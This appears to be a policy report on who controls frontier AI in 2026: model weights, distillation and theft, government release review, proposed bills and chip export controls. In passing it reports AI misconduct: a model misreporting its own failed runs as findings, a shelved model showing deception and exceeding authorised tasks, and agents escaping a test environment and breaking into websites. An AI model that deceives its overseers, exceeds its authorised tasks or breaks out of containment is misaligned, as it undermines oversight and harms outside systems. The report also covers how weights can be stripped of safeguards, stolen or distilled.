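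The contest was uneven. The people submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 attempts. Taking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the result. Humans had also chosen the problems and built the tests. Chen and colleagues accept these limits and suggest that humans set the goals, agents search for methods and humans then refine them.

The experiment also bears on how easily someone could copy a laboratory. Before each run the agents had to write up their method in a short paper, and they posted the result with the code to a shared forum. When the researchers removed the forum in one trial, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3 per cent, though a single run is only suggestive. Much of a team's know-how is knowledge of what it has tried, and here that was recorded in files. A laboratory that hands its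 research to AI agents may be putting knowledge its staff used to keep in their heads into files that a thief or a government could take.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to score because even experts struggle to tell good work from bad. Automated researchers could then produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A laboratory run mainly by models would still need people who can spot such errors.

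Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects and designing charts. In October the leading models met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch AI sets for its employees, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In one pilot experiment GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, as a junior researcher might, and 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that a competent supervisor would catch.

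A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, up from 65 per cent for its predecessor in October. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Epoch AI's staff analyse the AI industry and do not train frontier models, so the results apply only loosely to a laboratory like Anthropic. But the models' weakness in judgement fits METR's finding that the most important parts of training still need people.

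At the end of 2026, a state that seized a laboratory's chips and weights would get a fast and cheap research assistant, but would still need people to decide what it should work on and to notice when it was wrong. A state that can switch the model off has gained more, because an order that bars foreign staff from a company's best model now also takes away the tool that speeds up their research. Such an order will do the company more harm as the models improve.

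## Who holds the model weights

Unlike a chip, which can be in only one building at a time, model weights can be copied, so any number of people can hold and run the same model at once. The holders of some models' weights include a cloud company or a defence contractor, and anyone with an internet connection can download the weights of other models.

### What the file gives its holder

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a model's weights and architecture (the design that fixes how its layers connect) together make up the entire working model. Someone with both can run the model privately, copy it and train it further for a particular job. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the supplier of an open-weight model can't change or retire a copy already in use.

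The holder can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and UK AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. Other safeguards, such as monitoring users and banning those who misuse the model, work only while the developer controls access.

A model's weights are not enough to build the next model, and running them takes a lot of hardware. At one byte each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, which fills the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts that to 18 chips, though both versions need some extra memory to run. A university could run the model for its own researchers, but serving millions of people would take many such groups of chips running in parallel.

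### Where closed weights sit

Google, Meta and SpaceX can keep weights on machines they own. Each company's own employees are best placed to run a model on those machines without the company's consent, though they would have no legal right to do so. A government would need some legal power to demand a copy. Outsiders don't know how many employees can read the weights of a given model, or how many copies exist.

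OpenAI and Anthropic have to put their weights in other companies' data centres. A developer can encrypt the stored file, but chips can only run the model using decrypted weights. Some chips can hide the decrypted weights even from the machine's owner, but outsiders can't tell how much of either developer's rented computing power has this protection. Without it, a cloud company might be able to copy a customer's model, though it would risk a lawsuit and the loss of its other customers.

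If Microsoft lost its right to run OpenAI's models on its own machines, someone would still have to make sure it deleted the weights. Using several clouds, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, means trusting more companies with the weights.

Governments hold copies too. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, according to a Vox report quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory moved to a classified network that year. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that researchers would use it for national security work, including studies of how plutonium ages.

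Venado has 2,560 Nvidia superchips, each with a GPU about as powerful as an H100. Their combined computing power is roughly 0.15 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which is plenty to run o3 but far too little to train its successors. OpenAI would find it very hard to stop the laboratory from running the model, since the machine is on a secure government network. The laboratory's agreement with OpenAI determines whether it could lawfully keep using the model against OpenAI's wishes, but the detailed terms are not public. It is also not public whether laboratory staff can read or alter the weights.

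A government copy also becomes outdated quickly unless the developer supplies a new one. On Epoch AI's general capability index, o3 scores 147, while Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 152. The margins of error overlap, but anyone could probably download a better model than o3 within a year of its delivery to Los Alamos.

The Pentagon's copy of Claude became the subject of a lawsuit in 2026. The Pentagon argued that the military could not rely on Anthropic because the company might cut off its model at any time over its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once it was on classified military networks, Newsday reported. In a sworn declaration described by the website AIChief, an Anthropic executive said that a contractor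 runs the model on a system not connected to outside networks. He said that Anthropic has no remote switch or back door, and that the Pentagon must approve and install any update. The government has since backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

If that account is right, the Pentagon could in practice have kept running Claude without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic's usage policies ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the company had no technical way to enforce them on that network. It would have had to rely on its contract, the courts and whatever refusals it had trained into the model. Public accounts do not establish whether the Pentagon or its contractor could retrain Claude to remove those refusals.

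The Pentagon still had reason to worry about depending on Anthropic, because the company could decline to supply newer models or technical help. When the government ordered the military to stop using Claude, Anthropic offered to keep providing its models at nominal cost during the changeover, with support from its engineers. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer.

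### Weights that nobody can recall

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It also released a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). Willison (2026) noted the same day that customers could already buy access to K3 from seven providers through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. If Moonshot closed, or Beijing ordered it to withdraw K3, those providers could keep running their copies.

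Moonshot keeps some legal rights. The licence, as Willison quotes it, requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. A large American cloud company has good reason to comply because Moonshot could sue it, but a criminal running K3 on rented chips can ignore the licence.

Governments have more power over model weights before a release than after it. A Biden-era rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. In the summer of 2026, Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight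 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). China, which has drafted export rules for AI technology, could restrict future models from its own companies.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights with strong encryption, which the United States classed as a munition in the 1990s. Researchers and programmers spread the methods through academic papers and open-source software, industry lobbied against export controls, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled them. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because encryption runs on an ordinary computer and K3 needs dozens of expensive chips. A state that controls the chip supply can still limit how many copies of K3 run at once, even though it can't get the weights back.

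The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 well below the leading closed models in British and American hacking tests, but above GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model for such work. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

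Open models can also help defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, and The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. But attackers can use the same family of models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Nobody can now take that ability away from people who have downloaded the model.

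### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which is that the best open model is about three months behind closed models. Raschka takes an open model's score on an index of many tests, then finds the first publicly available closed model to reach the same level. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

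The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It has widened by a day each day since, and will continue to until someone releases a better open model. The original K3 was 95 days behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so a government that refused to use Chinese models would have had to accept a gap of almost six months.

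Other estimates vary with the skill being measured. Epoch AI found in May that, since January, open models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. For hacking, UK AISI estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated six to seven months for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, which would put open models further behind what developers can run internally.

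Even so, a lag of this length limits what a state gains by withholding a closed model. When K3.1 Pro came out in November, less than five months after the June order to Anthropic, it outscored Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Open models may have taken longer to catch up in hacking, the skill that reportedly worried Washington. The order could delay foreign access to Fable 5's level of general capability, but not for long while Moonshot kept publishing weights.

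### Distillation and theft

A closed model's capability can also spread without its developer's consent, for example through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival never gets the weights, and its copy is usually imperfect, but it gets good answers that would have been expensive to produce any other way. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have distilled its models, according to Harvard Law Review.

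Distillation works best on skills the stronger model will demonstrate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. One possible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave a rival with few good answers to copy. Hacking also takes long sequences of decisions, which may be harder to learn from another model's answers than essay writing is.

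Developers can limit how much each customer uses a model, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. But a rival can spread its questions over many accounts, and some honest customers also send millions of questions. The only sure defence is to keep the model private, which means giving up the revenue. If a developer or a government withdraws a model from sale, rivals can't collect more answers but keep those they already have.

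A government might try to use export law against distillation by arguing that giving a foreigner access to a model exports it. Harvard Law Review doubts this would work under current American rules. Those rules don't treat showing a foreign person in the United States a program's "object code", the form a computer executes, as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers are not transfers of the model just because someone might use them to distil it.

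Stolen weights are an exact copy of the model and are useful to anyone with enough chips to run them, whereas distillation is useful mainly to an organisation that can already train a good model. A thief may not need to break into a computer to get the weights. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

The size of the file gives developers some protection. A server that answers questions normally sends out small amounts of text, so a developer can cap how fast data leaves it. At 10 megabytes a second, a 2.8-terabyte file would take more than three days to copy, long enough for someone to notice. A cap does not stop an employee or a data-centre technician who can reach the disks. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, warned that if AI advanced rapidly, developers would need to start investing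 in securing their weights immediately.

Governments can prosecute thieves and help companies defend themselves against foreign spies. Export law may also help, since according to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign person access to weights probably counts as releasing controlled technology. But a foreign intelligence service will ignore licensing rules, and once it has a copy abroad, American courts have little power to recover it. The developer may not know about the theft, because it still has its own copy.

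## Who decides what is trained and released

In the United States, the European Union and China, developers decide for themselves whether to train a model, and no law requires them to get government permission before starting a training run. Governments get involved later, mostly around release. During 2026, the US government's role grew from occasional testing to something that critics on the left and the right call licensing, although officials still describe it as voluntary.

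### From training run to release

The table follows a closed American model through its life.

| Step | Who decides | What governments can require |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | The developer's executives | No permission; the EU must receive notice of very large runs |
| Use the model internally | The developer | California receives summaries of risk assessments |
| Let outsiders test it | The developer | Nothing by law in the United States or Britain, where government testing is voluntary |
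| Release it to chosen customers | The developer, sometimes with US officials | Nothing by law, though officials have asked to approve customers |
| Release it to everyone | The developer | Safety duties in the EU, disclosure in California |
| Withdraw it | The developer or a government | The US can use export controls, and the EU can order a withdrawal from its market |

When executives approve a large training run, they give up other uses of the company's chips until it ends. The data centre needs permits, but a developer that already has the computers can start training without one.

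The EU comes closest to requiring advance notice. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will take more than 10^25 operations, but it can start training without waiting for a reply. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would pass that threshold in about three days, so the rule covers every frontier model sold in Europe. Developers must also assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them or order them to withdraw a model.

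The United States also once required notice. President Biden's 2023 executive order told developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed later that year, makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks, describe new models when they release them and report serious incidents to the state. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state. However, the law only requires disclosure and gives California no power to refuse a training run or a release.

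Chinese rules in force since 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register before it offers a chatbot or similar service to the mainland public. The rules exempt research and development that stays inside the company.

Two decisions by Anthropic in 2026 show how much a developer can settle alone. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public, because the model was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave access to organisations it chose, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic therefore chose who got a head start on defence, based on evidence that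 outsiders could only partly check.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI set the standards that the model failed to meet, and could have lowered them. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

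### Who can overrule the chief executive

Directors can dismiss a chief executive who releases a model against their wishes, so it matters who appoints the directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect some of the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a board of five, of which the trustees would elect one at first, then two and eventually three, a majority. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees can also remove directors, and the company designed the Trust to keep them free of any financial interest in the company's success.

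Under this arrangement, the trustees influence a particular model only indirectly, by electing the directors who choose the chief executive. They may not have final control of the board either. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the details. All these accounts predate November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Companies often revise their charters when they list, so the accounts are a better guide to what Anthropic originally intended than to its current voting rules.

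Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and a safety committee can halt a release. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

A board's legal power over a chief executive is less effective if the staff side with the chief executive. OpenAI's directors acted within their rights when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

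### How American review grew

American officials began with testing agreements, under which developers let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. By May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them.

The White House then drafted an executive order for a broader scheme, but withdrew it when technology executives had already assembled for the signing, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*. The order President Trump signed on 2 June set the period for government review at 30 days, down from 90 in the draft.

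Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order does not limit how long these partners can have the model before the general public does.

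The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because the disclaimer covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorises. Other clauses preserve the agencies' existing legal powers and prevent companies from using the order to claim rights in court.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers, export control, to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a "stark contradiction" of the order. The disclaimer's wording allowed the move, but developers could now see what might happen to a company that displeased the government.

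On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said publicly that the government had requested it. He had already told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default (quoted in RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Hours after OpenAI's launch, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). OpenAI's full release followed on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light".

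The June order asked officials to design the review framework within 60 days. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft on 4 August. The officials did not plan to publish it. The threshold for a covered model is classified, but the framework is not. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

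*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to send models that were nearly finished. For 30 days, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access.

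That last condition could harm a developer more than the delay in sales, because its own researchers would lose some of the model's help for up to a month. It would also extend the government's influence beyond what a company sells to what it does internally.

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the framework secret gives an advantage to companies that have seen its rules. By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, the White House had still not done so by 13 October, and outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether developers could share a model with foreign governments.

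### The accord and the SI Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a separate accord on how companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a committee of directors read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

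Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

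In early December the six companies accepted deadlines for their promises (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

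The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The companies will also hire the auditors, which gives them some reason to go easy on the companies. None of the listed commitments gives the auditor or the SI Force a vote on whether to release a model. Even so, the government would know whom to ask when something went wrong, and directors could no longer easily claim they didn't know.

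### Whether review is still voluntary

No federal statute requires developers to submit models for review. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system unless an existing or new statute authorized it, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. That may well be right about a formal permit system, but the June action against Anthropic didn't need one because it relied on export law. A company could challenge such an action in court, but it might lose weeks of sales while its rivals kept selling.

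*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, warns that companies that stay out may also be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming trusted partners for other models. These look like ordinary incentives that a company could weigh and decline, whereas a threat to take its main product off the market is much harder to resist.

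Critics with different politics have concluded that review is compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, described the June order as a de facto preapproval regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees, and worries that a president could use secret approvals to reward allies and punish enemies. Conner wrote both the Center's article and the October piece that also calls the system de facto licensing, so those two count as one opinion.

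*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) treats the matter as settled. It remarks in brackets that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, but it gives no new example. The best public evidence still comes from June and July, when officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and then delayed one of OpenAI's.

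As of December 2026, review is therefore voluntary in law but probably close to compulsory for the few American companies whose closed models the NSA would count as covered. This is uncertain because the framework is secret and no developer is publicly known to have released such a model over the government's objection. Officials might do nothing if one did, but after June, few companies would want to be the first to test this. Developers that have weaker models or publish their weights can still release without asking.

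### Bills that would make it law

Three bills in Congress would replace this arrangement with written rules. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test | What a developer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | To meet government safety standards before using a model internally or releasing it |
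| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | To undergo evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the training run itself. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to their development, most obviously compute. Developers would still not need a permit for each run. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

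Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. The act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. None of the three would override stronger state laws. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more drastic bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, according to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.

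Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. The draft serves both Anthropic's interest in selling models and its interest in clear limits on official power, which is understandable after its experience in June.

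### A request to pause research

In early December the government tried to influence work before the release stage. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (cited in Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in encryption methods. According to Hashim and colleagues, the NSA also urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards.

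The companies replied publicly on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The companies appear to have partly met the NSA's concern without doing what it reportedly asked. Their silence about a pause does not prove that the research continued, but OpenAI had openly delayed GPT-5.6 when the government asked, and this time neither company publicly promised to stop. A research pause is also much harder to check than a delayed launch, which customers would notice. The NSA would need access to a company's internal records to know what its researchers were asking an unreleased model.

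The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, an American pause would delay repairs and might not prevent attacks from coming just as soon.

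### What officials do not see

Government reviewers see what a developer chooses to show them, as METR does at Anthropic. Under the August framework, they would also see the model late, after the developer had trained it and possibly used it internally for months. In the 30 days, officials could examine the model but would learn little about how it had behaved during training and any internal use.

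Developers have also kept incidents to themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before the public did and "kept it under wraps". Reuters published the story in September, a month after officials had shown companies the framework. The SI Force has since told companies to report such events, but it too will mostly depend on what they choose to report. An outside auditor could find some of what a company leaves out if the company gave it access to internal logs as well as finished reports.

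### Agreeing to slow down

A developer can hold back its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, but agreeing with competitors to all hold back is legally riskier. American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products could look like one even if the motive was safety.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show an agreement, and several executives voicing the same opinion is weak evidence of one. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown with one another at all.

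Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share safety research, but it would help less with an agreement to stop training, which restricts competition far more directly.

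A law ordering every developer to slow down would avoid most of this antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves. The SI Force's deadlines are a weaker substitute because six competitors accepted them voluntarily. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. The commission can decline to bring a case, but customers could still sue.

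## State control over the supply of chips

An American developer does not need any government's approval to start a training run, but it does need chips. Making these chips requires companies in at least four countries, so several governments have some power over the supply, including some in countries without a frontier developer.

### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs its own chips and Google designs its TPU chips with help from other American firms, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them for both. TSMC makes nearly all the world's most advanced AI processors. It prints their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light with a wavelength short enough to draw the tiny circuits. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines.

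A fast processor needs a fast supply of data, so each one sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. TSMC usually joins the memory to the processor, and other companies build the finished chips into servers.

The United States has direct authority over Nvidia and Google. It also claims authority over much of what foreign factories make, through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to foreign products made using certain American technology, software or equipment. All advanced chip factories use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and most chip designers use American software. In 2020 Washington applied a version of the rule to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and the Taiwanese chipmaker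 TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. A factory that ignored the rule would risk fines and the loss of American tools, software and spare parts.

### Why chips suit control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can keep them from a particular buyer, whereas anyone can use a published algorithm. They are quantifiable because officials can count the chips and the calculations they perform. The fourth reason is that very few companies make them.

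Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the concentration of the AI chip supply chain with that of the nuclear industry. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control because they could be used in weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes a treaty under which a state could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

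States have much less control over chips after they are sold. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on officials being able to check who is using a chip, whether it has passed through a third country and whether its owner is renting it out, but the controls provide no way to check. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how many calculations it performs, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips.

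*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gives a more general theory of this kind of power. It argues that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, because a bank or business gains most by joining the network everyone else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies capable of exploiting it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, after heavy American pressure, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected many Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. Those banks could no longer easily make or receive international payments.

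The theory fits chips well, although the hubs are spread over several countries. Washington uses the foreign direct product rule to extend its authority over tools and software to factories in other countries. It also gains information, because exporters have to investigate their customers and report some of what they find.

A state that uses a chokepoint gives its targets a reason to find a way around it or to use a chokepoint of their own. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses that those companies own. China announced broad new controls on rare earths the next month, and in November both governments suspended their measures. The American rule remains on hold until 10 January 2027, according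 to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

### American controls since 2022

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sending the best AI chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, covering slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that never took full effect |
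| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip |
| August 2025 | H20 licences in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200, with 25 per cent going to the government |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

The first controls applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips and kept selling them to China. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these modified chips, which Nvidia had sold legally. The 2023 rule covered these chips too, because it dropped the test of connection speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates much more slowly than an H100 but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than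 to training them.

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have controlled chip sales almost everywhere, with countries sorted into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, could have bought chips fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo would have remained barred from buying them. All other countries would have faced limits, with a basic national allowance equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years, though some companies could have qualified for more.

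The Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted open-weight models. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about a month to perform that many operations, which is ten times the EU's notification threshold.

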